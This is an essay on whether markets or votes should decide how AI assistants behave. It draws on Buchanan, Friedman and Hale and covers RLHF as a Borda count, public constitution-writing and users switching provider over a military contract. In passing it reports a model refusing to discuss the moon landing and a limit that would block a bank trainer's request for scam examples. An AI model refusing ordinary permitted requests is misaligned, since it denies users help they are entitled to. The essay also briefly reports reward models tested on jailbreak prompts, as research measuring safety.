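# Markets and votes as ways of choosing how AI behaves

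## What does it mean to choose AI behaviour by purchase or by vote?

Markets and elections are two ways of turning many people's preferences into an outcome. In a market, each person buys what she wants from what is on sale, while in an election everyone casts a ballot and the result binds winners and losers alike. Economists and political theorists have long compared the two, usually with ordinary goods on one side and laws on the other. The comparison now also applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because people want different things from AI assistants. One person wants an assistant that points out every weakness in her essay, another wants encouragement first, and a third wants an assistant that admits its doubts and suggests a second opinion. The company that trains the assistant can settle such disagreements alone, but if it wants to give users a say, markets and votes are the two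 obvious ways to do so.

A preference ordering is one person's ranking of the options from best to worst. Economists usually require it to be transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The ordering records that she prefers a blunt assistant to a warm one, but not by how much. Aggregation is any procedure that turns many people's preferences into an outcome. Under market choice, each person buys the product she prefers from those on offer. Under voting, each person casts a ballot and one result applies to everyone in the group, including those who voted for something else.

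### Separate outcomes and shared ones

Ten people can each buy a different hat, but ten people who vote on the route of a road get one road. The outcomes differ partly because buying and voting are different procedures, and partly because people have to share a road, while each can have their own hat.

*The Calculus of Consent*, by the American economist James Buchanan and his colleague Gordon Tullock, uses the choice to wear red underwear as an example of a decision people can make separately, since it presumably imposes no cost on anyone else. Buchanan and Tullock defined "external costs" as those a person expects to bear because of other people's actions, over which she has no direct control. They distinguished these from "decision-making costs", which she expects to bear by taking part in an organised activity (long meetings, for instance). Because the underwear imposes no external costs,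 there is no reason to make the choice collectively. The broader term "external effect" covers any cost or benefit that falls on someone who took no part in the choice.

A purchase does not always give people separate outcomes, however. In *Voting Versus the Market*, the Italian legal and political theorist Bruno Leoni (1991) imagined 100 people with one dollar each. Fifty-one of them pool their money to buy the only gadget for sale, which costs 51 dollars, and the other 49 go without. Leoni meant this to illustrate majority rule, in which 51 voters count as if they were all 100 and the other 49 count as nothing. But the people in his example are making a purchase, and buying avoids an all-or-none result only if there are enough units of the good to go round. Leoni accordingly limited his praise of the market to divisible goods, which he took to be the usual case.

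AI models fit neither picture neatly. One person's use of a model does not stop others from using it, so no group of 49 has to go without. But if a company trains a model to answer in a single manner, every user gets answers in that manner. A user who dislikes it and stays is in much the same position as Leoni's losing voter, who receives something she does not want and pays for it anyway. In what follows, "shared behaviour" means one way of behaving that applies to all users of a model, and "separate versions" means different behaviour for different users, through rival products, settings or personalisation.

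### The layers at which AI behaviour is set

How much of an assistant's behaviour can differ from person to person depends on who sets it and when. The provider is the company that trains and offers the model. An operator is a business, such as a tutoring firm, that builds a product on a provider's model and can adjust how the model behaves. The user is the person who types the question.

OpenAI, the provider of ChatGPT, sets out a "chain of command" for instructions from each of these parties in its *Model Spec* (2025, 27 October edition). A model should follow the instructions of users and developers (OpenAI's word for operators) unless they fall into specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer. OpenAI says it ranks instructions this way because its overarching goals are too broad to dictate what a model should do when those goals conflict. According to the company's *Our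 approach to the Model Spec*, every policy and instruction carries an authority level, and the higher level should prevail in a conflict.

This produces four layers. The top layer consists of hard limits, which neither operators nor users can change. OpenAI describes its own as a relatively small set of rules, mostly prohibitions, and gives the example of a user asking for help making a bomb, which no setting allows. The second layer is a larger set of defaults, which are how a model behaves when nobody has changed its settings. OpenAI's policy against abusive language is a default, and it should generally give way if a user asks the model to roast her. The third layer is operator settings. For example, the tutoring firm might tell the model to give hints and withhold answers. The fourth is user settings, which include menu options and plain requests in the conversation.

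The layers differ in how many people have to share the result. Everyone who uses a given model shares its hard limits, and a user who objects can only switch to another provider. If a limit exists to protect third parties, they may fear that very switch. Operator settings apply to smaller groups, such as the pupils on one tutoring app, who all get the same manner from it but would get a different one from a rival app. Users who are willing and able to change a default are not bound by it, but it determines what they get if they never open the settings. User settings, at least those for tone, come closest to a purchase that affects only the buyer.

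Neither purchasing nor voting is confined to one layer. A school could let its pupils vote on the tone of the class assistant, which is an operator setting. If a user changes provider because the old model refuses, under any settings, something that the new one will do, she is choosing between hard limits by purchase. A provider could also put a proposed hard limit to a vote of its users. For any AI behaviour, it therefore helps to ask separately who chooses it and how many people must live with the same choice.

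### Buchanan's six differences

The classic comparison of markets and votes is "Individual Choice in Voting and the Market" (Buchanan, 1954; translated into French as *Vote et marché*), which asked how an individual's act of choosing differs between buying and voting. Buchanan wanted to follow up on his recent review of the book in which the economist Kenneth Arrow presented his impossibility theorem, a result about the limits of combining individual preferences (Brioni, 2025, *Bruno Leoni, James M. Buchanan, and the Quest for a Theory*).

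Buchanan named six differences:

- Certainty: a buyer knows what her choice will directly bring her, while a voter cannot know which option will win.
- Social participation: a voter is aware of helping to decide for the group, while a buyer takes products and prices as given and decides for herself.
- Responsibility: a buyer alone answers for her decision, while voters divide the responsibility and any of them can abstain.
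- The nature of the alternatives: a buyer can usually take more of one thing and less of another, while the options on a ballot tend to exclude each other.
- Coercion: a voter may have to accept a result that she voted against, while a buyer, in Buchanan's view, never faces this directly.
- Power: votes are equal, at least ideally, while buyers normally come to the market with unequal means.

He conceded that he had separated these points somewhat arbitrarily and that each broadly implies the others. Brioni quotes, from the English original, his observation that a person in a market chooses on her own behalf, while a voter chooses on behalf of the whole group. Several of the points follow from this difference, namely the voter's uncertainty about the result, her sense of taking part in something social and her exposure to unwelcome results.

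Buchanan compared ideal types, which are deliberately simplified models of each mechanism. His market has perfect competition, so no single buyer or seller can move a price, and his vote takes place in what he called pure democracy. He also assumed that a person knows as much about the consequences of each option when she votes as when she buys, although he suspected that real buyers know more. He said his conclusions would have to change where competition is imperfect or democracy less than pure, but he did not try to work out how. A market in which a few large companies train the leading AI models does not closely match his ideal type, and neither would a poll that a company runs among its own customers. The six differences are therefore best read as claims to test in the case of AI.

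He also did not try to rank markets and votes by how well they achieve particular social goals, or assume that people can always choose between the two. Some things go to a vote because no individual could sensibly buy them for herself.

Buchanan also warned against the slogan "one dollar, one vote", which treats spending as a form of voting and which he thought at best partly appropriate. The slogan draws attention only to inequality of power. If everyone had the same capacity to earn, that inequality would disappear, but the other five differences would remain, including that a buyer knows what she is about to get and a voter does not. People also use dollars and votes differently. A buyer can split her income among many goods, and a dollar she spends on one is no longer available for another. A voter typically has a single vote that she cannot divide, and she gets a new one for the next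 decision. Buchanan wrote that for a market to resemble an election in this respect, each person would have to spend everything she had on one good in each period, and most of the goods now on sale would disappear.

Leoni, who reached several of Buchanan's conclusions independently, leaned towards treating them as a case against voting. He described a vote as closer to a battle than to a trade, with allies and enemies in place of partners. Brioni argues that Buchanan did not intend them that way, and Buchanan's article supports this reading. On this reading, people may reasonably put up with some coercion because voting evens out the differences in power that they find in the market and gives them a stronger sense of taking part. Buchanan thought that the market does better on individual freedom and on consistency in individual behaviour, but that a vote may bring out more concern for the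 general interest. He left it to the people involved to decide which of these matters most.

### One hundred users and three assistants

A small invented example makes the two mechanisms easier to compare. One hundred users choose among three styles of assistant. Style A is blunt and states faults without softening them. Style B is warm and starts with what is good. Style C is cautious, qualifies its claims and recommends checking them. The three assistants are equally capable and refuse the same requests, so they differ only in manner, and each user's choice affects nobody else. The users fall into three groups:

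| Number of users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | A (blunt) | B (warm) | C (cautious) |
| 35 | B (warm) | C (cautious) | A (blunt) |
| 20 | C (cautious) | A (blunt) | B (warm) |

Suppose they must all share one style and choose it by plurality vote, in which each person names one option and the option with the most votes wins. If everyone votes for their favourite, A, the blunt assistant, wins with 45 votes, against 35 for B and 20 for C. Of the 55 users who voted for B or C, 20 get their second choice and 35 get the style they like least.

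The group could also vote on the styles two at a time. A beats B by 65 to 35, because the 45 and the 20 both rank A higher. B beats C by 80 to 20, because the 45 and the 35 both rank B higher. But C beats A by 55 to 45, because the 35 and the 20 both rank C higher. Each user's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a circle, which is called a majority cycle. Whichever style the group adopts, a majority would prefer one of the others.

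If each user picks her own version, 45 choose the blunt assistant, 35 the warm one and 20 the cautious one. All 100 get their first choice, and no one has to ask which style is best for the group.

The example favours separate versions partly because of what it assumes. It assumes that all three styles are sold at prices their users will pay, which ignores what it costs a provider to make and maintain each version. The rankings also don't show how much the 45 care about bluntness. The most important assumption, though, is that the styles differ only in manner. If "cautious" instead meant an assistant that refuses to help with dangerous projects, and "blunt" meant one that helps with anything, all 100 users could still get their first choice, but the people outside the hundred whom those projects endanger would have no say.

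## How do purchases and votes shape AI systems now?

The hundred users in the example could see all three styles and knew whether they were voting or buying. Users of real assistants see their choices less clearly. Before someone opens a chatbot, its provider has usually trained it on other people's judgments and may also have asked members of the public what its rules should be. The user can then choose a provider, a product and some settings.

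### Training as an unannounced vote

Developers train a language model first to continue text and then to give the kind of answer people want. A common method for the second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses many of these picks to train a reward model, a second program that scores answers. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

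The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers x and y have the scores r(x) and r(y), the predicted probability that a rater picks x is

exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))).

Equal scores give a prediction of 50%, and a wider gap pushes it closer to 0% or 100%. The formula has no term for who the rater is. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this makes raters interchangeable. If 65% of them pick x, the method treats the other 35% as random deviations from a shared judgment, although those raters may want something different.

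Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed what happens to that disagreement in training. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the training data, such as the rater's identity. They proved that under hidden context the standard method ranks answers by Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. In an election with ranked ballots, a candidate gets one point each time a voter ranks a rival below him. In training, an answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the answers it could be compared with.

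Suppose the hundred users from the example are the raters, and the three answers to a prompt are blunt, warm and cautious. Their rankings give these results:

| Answer | Wins against blunt | Wins against warm | Wins against cautious | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (blunt) | – | 65% | 45% | 55% |
| B (warm) | 35% | – | 80% | 57.5% |
| C (cautious) | 55% | 20% | – | 37.5% |

The warm answer ranks first because it beats the cautious answer by a large margin, although only 35 of the hundred people like it best and the other 65 prefer the blunt answer to it. In a plurality vote, the same hundred people chose the blunt style.

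The fitted scores follow the same order. If the cautious answer has a score of zero, the best fit gives about 0.48 to the blunt answer and 0.54 to the warm one. From those scores, the reward model predicts that 52% of raters would pick warm over blunt, but only 35% do. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof of why the scores rank the answers by average win rate. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one, because otherwise a small change in its score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so it also means a higher actual average. The averages match even when the prediction for a particular pair is badly wrong.

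Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no group of raters strongly objects to. Critics of the Borda rule have long complained that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. A developer may well want compromise answers, but the training method applies a voting rule even when its designers mean to take no position on how to combine preferences, as An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*.

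The outcome also depends on which answers are compared. Suppose the developer adds a second warm answer, nearly identical to the first, and raters split evenly between the two. The blunt answer's average rises to 58% and the first warm answer's falls to 55%, so the blunt answer now ranks first even though no rater has changed her mind. Halpern and colleagues expect near-copies to be common because language models can easily produce many phrasings of the same answer.

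Raters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If ten of the 45 raters who like the blunt answer best falsely picked the cautious answer over the warm one, the warm answer's average would drop to 52.5% and the blunt answer would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to do this, as voters do in any Borda election, though a rater would need some idea of how the others were answering.

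The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models are trained on few comparisons and have to estimate the rest. Many developers also reduce the picks on each pair to the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues say this leads to a different rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the example each answer wins one, so all three tie. Fitting one score to many people's picks always involves some rule for settling their disagreements, but it is not necessarily the Borda rule, and few raters or users know which rule it is.

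Siththaranjan and colleagues also found the effect of hidden disagreement in real training data. They used a dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They then tested reward models on "jailbreaks", which are prompts that try to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness picks scored the harmful answer above the safe one for under 4% of the prompts, compared with 25% for a model trained on all the picks. When they instead estimated a range of scores for each answer and judged it by the bottom of that range, the best version reduced the figure to 13%, with slightly lower accuracy on ordinary helpfulness. These raters differed because they had different instructions, which is not the same as having different values, but a reward model trained only on their picks cannot distinguish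 the two causes or measure how strongly anyone felt.

### Asking the public about written rules

A developer can also write a "constitution" of principles, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and train the model to follow them. Anthropic calls this method Constitutional AI. People can vote on such a list, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate it more easily than the opaque choices of paid raters.

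In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe was the first such vote whose results were used to train a model. The team, from Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements and can add their own. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and statements that could not be used in training, which left 275 statements.

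To choose among these, the researchers first used the voting patterns to sort participants into opinion groups, and found two. They then multiplied the share of one group that agreed with a statement by the share of the other. The cut-off was about 0.72. A statement backed by 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller would score 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 and fail, even though roughly three quarters of all participants would support it if the larger group were twice the size of the smaller. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right, because a majority could not override the other opinion group. But a minority spread across both groups had no such protection, since a statement that one person in ten rejects in each group scores 0.81 and passes.

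About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do rather than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution. Both did equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the public model had lower scores for social bias in all nine categories tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other refused to answer. Huang and colleagues could not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution, so these differences are only indirect evidence that the votes had the effect the voters wanted.

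The researchers also made many decisions that the participants did not. They wrote the 21 statements that opened the discussion, moderated the rest, set the cut-off so that the list would be about as long as Anthropic's, merged similar statements, and reworded them as instructions. Nobody voted on which principle should give way when two conflict, so that choice was left to the model.

OpenAI consulted the public differently for its Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on contested subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking, rather than voting on the rules themselves. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and compared its rankings with the participants'.

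People agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure measures only agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI notes that the model's earlier training had used data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the Spec.

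Researchers and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which then went through OpenAI's internal review. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary news account, reports that OpenAI clarified its rule on political content but declined to allow political content tailored to particular audiences and put off a decision on erotica, although participants favoured both. OpenAI said it was cautious because people had judged single answers and had not been asked to consider wider effects, such as mass political manipulation. That is a fair objection to treating the rankings as binding, but it also means that participants only advised OpenAI, which did not check the final proposals with them.

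In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published more of the same participants' responses in *CoVal*. Besides ranking answers, participants had rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could write their own. For a prompt about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, the criteria included giving both sides and citing real trials. The full dataset includes contradictory criteria. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the participants' dominant views.

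Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, who ranked fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. They combined these into a single crowd ranking by averaging the positions people gave each answer. When everyone ranks the same answers, this is a Borda count again, though this time the researchers chose it openly. The criteria predicted the order of about three quarters of the pairs in the crowd's ranking, but only a little over 60% of individual people's preferences between two answers. The researchers offer the criteria as a tool for studying disagreement and don't claim that they settle how a model should behave.

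### What operators and users can change

OpenAI says it also offers personalisation and custom personalities because no single set of behaviours will suit everyone. How far these can go depends on the authority levels in the Model Spec. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, links to the 18 December 2025 edition and lists the levels as root, system, developer and user. Because developers rank above users, a pupil whose tutoring app withholds answers cannot change this by asking and can only switch to another app.

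OpenAI is counting on competition to discourage developers from restricting their users too tightly. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that the February 2025 edition of the Model Spec predicted such developers would be less competitive in an open market. This may be true of restrictions that users notice and dislike, but it is less convincing for a pupil whose school picked the app, or for a user who cannot know that the developer gave the model any instructions.

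Public consultation does little to fill this gap at the top of the hierarchy. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes from public input when they would affect higher levels, so surveys are least likely to change the rules that no setting can alter.

A user who objects to one of those rules could turn to an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and train it further. That gives the user or operator much more control than a settings menu does, potentially including control over the hard limits. The user can also keep the version she chose, whereas a provider that runs the model on its own servers can change it later. But removing the hard limits can harm the outsiders they protected, as at the end of the invented example. Most users also lack the skill or equipment to retrain a model, so in practice they choose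 among versions that someone else has made.

### Switching provider over a military contract

In late February 2026, Anthropic declined to partner with the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War). OpenAI then announced a deal that, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), in effect replaced Anthropic with ChatGPT in classified settings. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the contract's value at up to $200 million.

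Some of the public reacted within hours. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. On Saturday 28 February, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% from the day before. One-star reviews rose by 775%. US downloads of Claude grew by 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, when the app reached the top of Apple's US app store. On 2 March, Claude's US downloads overtook ChatGPT's for the first time.

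These percentages make the shift look larger than it was. Lee gives no absolute number of uninstalls, and ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's. Claude's daily American users rose by 12% on the Friday. If the same ratio held for daily users in the United States, that increase would equal about 0.2% of ChatGPT's daily American users. ChatGPT's daily American users fell by 13% on the Saturday, but were down only 2% compared with the previous week. Visits to its American website fell by 17% compared with the previous week, so the app figures alone may understate the reaction.

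The contract probably caused much of the surge, given the timing. Claude's recently released feature for importing a user's memory from another assistant may also have contributed, and reaching the top of an app store brings in people who have never heard of the dispute. Downloads do not show whether someone gave up ChatGPT or now uses both. The figures also stop on 3 March, which is too early to tell how many people stayed with Claude.

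The episode is good evidence that some users will change provider over a company's values, and can do so quickly, but it is much weaker evidence about how they want an assistant to behave. They were reacting to whom OpenAI worked with, and ChatGPT would have answered an ordinary user's questions the same way before and after the deal. The total number of uninstalls also doesn't separate users who opposed all military work from those who objected only to particular terms, so OpenAI could not tell from it which contract, if any, each group would have accepted.

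## Does a market avoid coercing the minority?

A ChatGPT user who disliked OpenAI's military contract could delete the app without winning over a majority of users. Defenders of markets see this as one of the main advantages of markets over elections. In *Capitalism and Freedom*, the American economist Milton Friedman (1962) wrote that a market permits "unanimity without conformity", meaning that everyone who takes part agrees to what they get, although different people get different things.

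### Consent on both sides of a sale

Friedman reasoned that both sides gain from a voluntary exchange if they know what they are agreeing to, since either could refuse a deal that didn't benefit it. He compared a market to an election in which each man votes for the colour of tie he wants and gets it, whatever colour most other men prefer. An elected assembly can't give each voter his own choice in this way, even if parties hold seats in proportion to their votes, because it usually has to pass one law for everybody.

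Separate purchases gave each of the hundred users in the earlier example her favourite style of assistant. Friedman thought that they also reduce social conflict, because every extra matter that people must settle jointly puts some strain on a society, especially where they feel deeply and disagree. He accepted that people must decide on some goods jointly. Two neighbours cannot have different amounts of national defence, so they have to argue, vote and accept the result.

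Buchanan similarly argued that a buyer, unlike a voter, never faces coercion directly. In his ideal market, where producers can supply any quantity of a good, each dollar a person spends buys something she chose, so she is never in a defeated minority. Buchanan admitted that a product can disappear when too few people buy it, and a minority's preferred version may never go on sale if sales would not cover the fixed costs. He classed this as regret rather than coercion, because nobody cancels a choice the buyer has already made. He added that voters also wish for options that never reach the ballot.

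That reply works better for a hat than for an AI model, because a provider can change a model that runs on its own servers after selling access to it. Buchanan could answer that a subscriber who dislikes the change is back in the market, where the old product is no longer available. She can cancel, but if she has built her work around the old behaviour, leaving may cost her far more than the subscription did.

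Friedman offered Hollywood as a case of a market protecting an unpopular minority. From 1947 the American film industry blacklisted about 150 writers as suspected communists or sympathisers. But producers wanted good scripts, and some bought them from blacklisted writers who used false names. One of them, Dalton Trumbo, won an Academy Award as "Robert Rich". Friedman cited a January 1959 *Time* article which said that blacklisted writers had reportedly written at least 15% of current films. He concluded that the profit motive had defeated the blacklist. But private companies had excluded these writers in the first place, and the writers spent more than a decade hiding their names.

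Friedman blamed collusion for that exclusion. He wrote that exchange is truly voluntary only when nearly equivalent alternatives exist, so a market protects a buyer or a worker only if they can go to someone else. A few AI providers could all refuse the same lawful request, by agreement or because they face the same pressures, and switching between them would not help the user. The person who uses an assistant is also not always the person who agreed to buy it. For example, a school may choose the tutoring app its pupils use.

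### Freedom, power and property

Buchanan took his idea of freedom from Frank Knight, an economist at the University of Chicago. Knight defined freedom narrowly, as the absence of coercion, and distinguished it from power. A person is unfree when someone prevents her from using the capacities she has. Her power is how much those capacities allow her to do. Someone who cannot afford the best assistant therefore has less power than a richer user but is just as free. This distinction let Buchanan concede that inequality among buyers affects how much their preferences count, and still maintain that the market leaves them freer than a vote does.

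His conclusion depends on what counts as coercion. Three decades earlier, the American legal scholar Robert Hale had argued in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) that markets are full of it. Hale was answering the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who thought that a government protecting property merely stops people from using force against owners. Hale objected that the law also forbids non-owners from touching the property, even peacefully. The owner can lift this ban and can charge for doing so.

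Hale describes someone who pays five cents for a bag of peanuts as buying legal permission to eat them. The price stays low because she can go to another owner or do without. A worker with no property is in a worse position, because the law forbids him to eat other people's food, farm their land or use their machines. He must accept some employer's terms or starve. Hale thought customers' payments were compulsory in the same sense as a tax on tobacco. In both cases the only penalty for not paying is going without, and that is enough to make the buyers pay.

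The same description fits an AI subscription. A provider keeps its model's trained parameters on its own servers, and the law helps it keep other people out. A subscriber pays for permission to use the model on the provider's terms, including its hard limits. If she broke in, copied the parameters and removed a limit she disliked, a court could punish her even if her use of the copy harmed nobody.

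Many people would reply that a seller who declines to sell is not threatening anyone. Hale considered several ways to distinguish coercive demands from other demands. One is to call a demand coercive only when it comes with a threat to break a legal duty, but then every legal system forbids private coercion by definition, however harsh its laws. Another is to require a threat to break a moral duty. In that case, we have to decide that the conduct is wrong before we can call it coercive, so its coerciveness cannot be our reason for thinking it wrong.

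Property rights pose a serious difficulty for Buchanan. Knight defines a person as free if she can use her capacities, and those depend partly on what she legally owns. Friedman himself called property rights complex social creations, and asked whether an airline must pay a landowner to fly over his land or the landowner must pay the airline to stay away. Two people can bargain only after someone has settled that question, and in a democracy the answer usually traces back to a vote.

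But Hale uses the word so broadly that it no longer distinguishes markets from votes. He also counted as coercion the pressure that customers exert by withholding their cash and workers by withholding their labour, and he insisted that calling an act coercive does not condemn it. If so, the useful comparison is how much a person loses by refusing and what else she could do. The economist Friedrich Hayek had a test of this kind, which *Hayek's Conception of Freedom* quotes. He held that a seller's conditions are coercive only if the service is crucial to the buyer's existence or to preserving what she most values. By this test, a user who cannot get a warm tone has not been coerced, but someone who could apply for a disability benefit only through one company's assistant might have a real complaint about its terms.

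Buchanan's contrast survives only as a difference of degree, and it does not always favour the market. A buyer with several comparable assistants to choose from can turn any of them down, while a citizen who loses a vote on a law must obey it. But if a company polls its users about a default, the losers can leave, so they are under less pressure than a buyer who has only one provider.

### People outside the sale

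The minority can also include people who are not buyers. Friedman's unanimity covers only the people who take part in an exchange, and he recognised that an exchange can harm others. He called external effects "neighborhood effects" and gave the example of a man who pollutes a stream. The polluter in effect forces people downstream to exchange good water for bad. They might have agreed to this for a price, but acting alone they cannot refuse the exchange or make him pay.

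Suppose a man subscribes to an assistant that will write anything, and uses it to pose as a bank in messages to a thousand pensioners. He and the provider both agreed to the sale and profit from it, but the pensioners had no part in it. Competition protects buyers from bad deals, but not the pensioners from fraud. It even makes it easier for the man to find a provider that will help him, because if one refuses, he can try another.

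An assistant's tone of voice differs from its willingness to help with fraud or weapons mainly in who is harmed by a bad choice. A user who finds her assistant too blunt is the one who suffers, and she can change it. Fraud harms strangers, although a court can sometimes make the culprit repay them. Help with a biological weapon could kill great numbers of people, and no later payment could make up for that.

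An assistant's tone can affect people other than its user. Flattering a manager about a bad plan may make life harder for her staff, and some people mind what others use even when it doesn't affect them directly. Yet *The Calculus of Consent* warns against treating every external effect as a reason for a collective decision, because making the decision also takes time and effort. A ballot on one manager's settings would not be worth that effort.

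Buchanan and Tullock also pointed out that people can sometimes remove an external effect by private agreement. Residents who suffer from a factory's smoke could buy the factory together and install equipment to reduce the smoke. If bargaining took no time, effort or money, they would do so whenever the smoke hurt them more than stopping it would cost. The pensioners can't do this because they don't know which subscriber will write to them, he has every reason to hide, and there are far too many possible victims to negotiate as a group. Buchanan and Tullock thought collective action could be worthwhile in this kind of case.

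A defender of markets can object that fraud is already a crime. Friedman wanted government to prevent force, enforce contracts and act as umpire, so a free market in assistants need not give fraudsters a licence. But the market then avoids harming outsiders only with the help of rules that people make collectively. Criminal law also mostly works after the event, provided the police can find the culprit, whereas a hard limit on the model can prevent the harm beforehand.

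However, the limit also hurts some people. A bank employee who trains staff to spot scams may need realistic scam messages, and a model that refuses to write them is less useful to her. Friedman noted that when governments try to correct external effects, they usually create new ones because they fail to compensate everyone the correction hurts. He proposed drawing up a balance sheet for each case and giving heavy weight to any loss of freedom.

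Sales figures are a poor guide to that balance. Buchanan described a businessman who would put up billboards in an unregulated market but might vote to ban them. The businessman may think a ban is better for the community, or he may expect to do better himself if nobody has billboards. The second motive requires no public spirit. A café owner might use an assistant to write fake reviews because her rivals do, and still vote for a limit that stopped every café from doing it. As a buyer she can change only her own conduct, so her purchase does not show that she approves of the practice.

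Voting protects outsiders only if they can vote too. Buchanan's other example concerns competing firms whose customers would buy nearly as much at a higher price. Each firm acting alone would produce all it could sell at a profit, but the firms might all vote for a government limit on output. The limit would raise the price, so the firms would gain and their customers would pay more. A provider holds a similar vote if it asks only its subscribers, and not people who have never used the product, whether to relax a rule against impersonating banks.

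### How many people should have to agree

A group that decides together can still protect its minority by requiring more than a bare majority. Friedman treated majority rule as an expedient and thought more serious questions need larger majorities. He wrote that few people would let a bare majority settle questions of free speech.

*The Calculus of Consent* turns this intuition into a method for choosing a voting rule. In it, a person must pick the rule before she knows which decisions will come up or which side she will be on. She weighs the external costs of other people's decisions against the decision-making costs of reaching agreement.

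External costs fall as the number of people who must agree rises. Buchanan and Tullock imagined a town where any resident could order repairs to her own street and charge all taxpayers for them. Each resident would order too many, because she would get most of the benefit and pay only a small share of the bill. If two residents had to agree, fewer bad projects would go ahead, and if everyone had to agree, no project would go ahead against anyone's will.

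Decision-making costs, by contrast, rise as a project needs more supporters. When it needs only a few, its backers can replace anyone who asks too much, but as the requirement nears unanimity they run out of replacements, so each person can hold out for a larger share of the gains. Buchanan and Tullock thought that bargaining costs under unanimity might approach infinity in a large group.

The best rule makes the sum of the two costs as small as possible. Buchanan and Tullock drew their curves without numbers, so the following figures are invented. In a group of 100, let k be the number who must agree before the group acts. Let the external cost be 100 − k and the decision-making cost k²/100. The total is then

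100 − k + k²/100 = 75 + (k − 50)²/100.

The squared term cannot be negative, so the total is smallest when k = 50, where it equals 75. Requiring one more person's agreement reduces external costs by more than it raises bargaining costs until k reaches 50, and by less after that.

Suppose the decisions can do more damage, so that the external cost is 1.6(100 − k). The total becomes 96 + (k − 80)²/100, and the best rule moves up to k = 80.

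| Number who must agree (k) | Decision-making cost | Total with external cost 100 − k | Total with external cost 1.6(100 − k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 99.01 | 158.41 |
| 25 | 6.25 | 81.25 | 126.25 |
| 50 | 25 | 75 | 105 |
| 80 | 64 | 84 | 96 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The answer of 50 in the milder case results from the formula chosen here, so it doesn't support majority rule. Buchanan and Tullock found nothing in their analysis that distinguishes 51% from other percentages. In practice, a group of 100 would want to require at least 51 people to agree, because if 50 were enough, two opposing halves could each authorise their own plan. The formula also understates how hard it is to reach unanimity, because it doesn't include the sudden jump in difficulty when people hold out.

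The same method helps people decide whether to hold a vote at all. Suppose the typical person expects it to cost her 90 if the group leaves the matter to individual purchases. In the milder case, a vote is worth having under any rule from 12 to 88, because each costs her less than 90. In the more dangerous case, even the best rule costs her 96, so she would rather leave the matter to the market. People therefore need to know what majority a vote will require before they can sensibly decide whether to hold it.

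Buchanan and Tullock expected people to insist on near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their personal or property rights. They gave the example of American towns where changing the permitted use of a plot of land may require the consent of nearly all nearby property owners, who are the people the change could hurt.

Loosening a hard limit is one of these dangerous decisions. Suppose a model refuses to give detailed help with breaking into computer systems, and the hundred are to vote on removing the refusal. Losing a vote about the default tone leaves someone with an irritating assistant, whereas losing this one could let a criminal use the model's help to steal her savings. If she puts the expected damage at 1.6 times that of the milder case, she should want the change to require 80 votes, so that any 21 people could keep the limit. Leaving the matter to purchases would presumably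 cost her much more than 96, because any provider could then sell the help to anyone. The number 80 depends on invented costs, but on this account the required majority should rise with the harm a wrong decision could do.

The threshold protects only the people whose votes count towards it. If all one hundred voters are customers of the provider, even a unanimous vote can leave everyone else unprotected. In the zoning case, a town can identify the affected neighbours on a map, but a computer criminal could harm almost anyone with a bank account.

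### The advantage of the status quo

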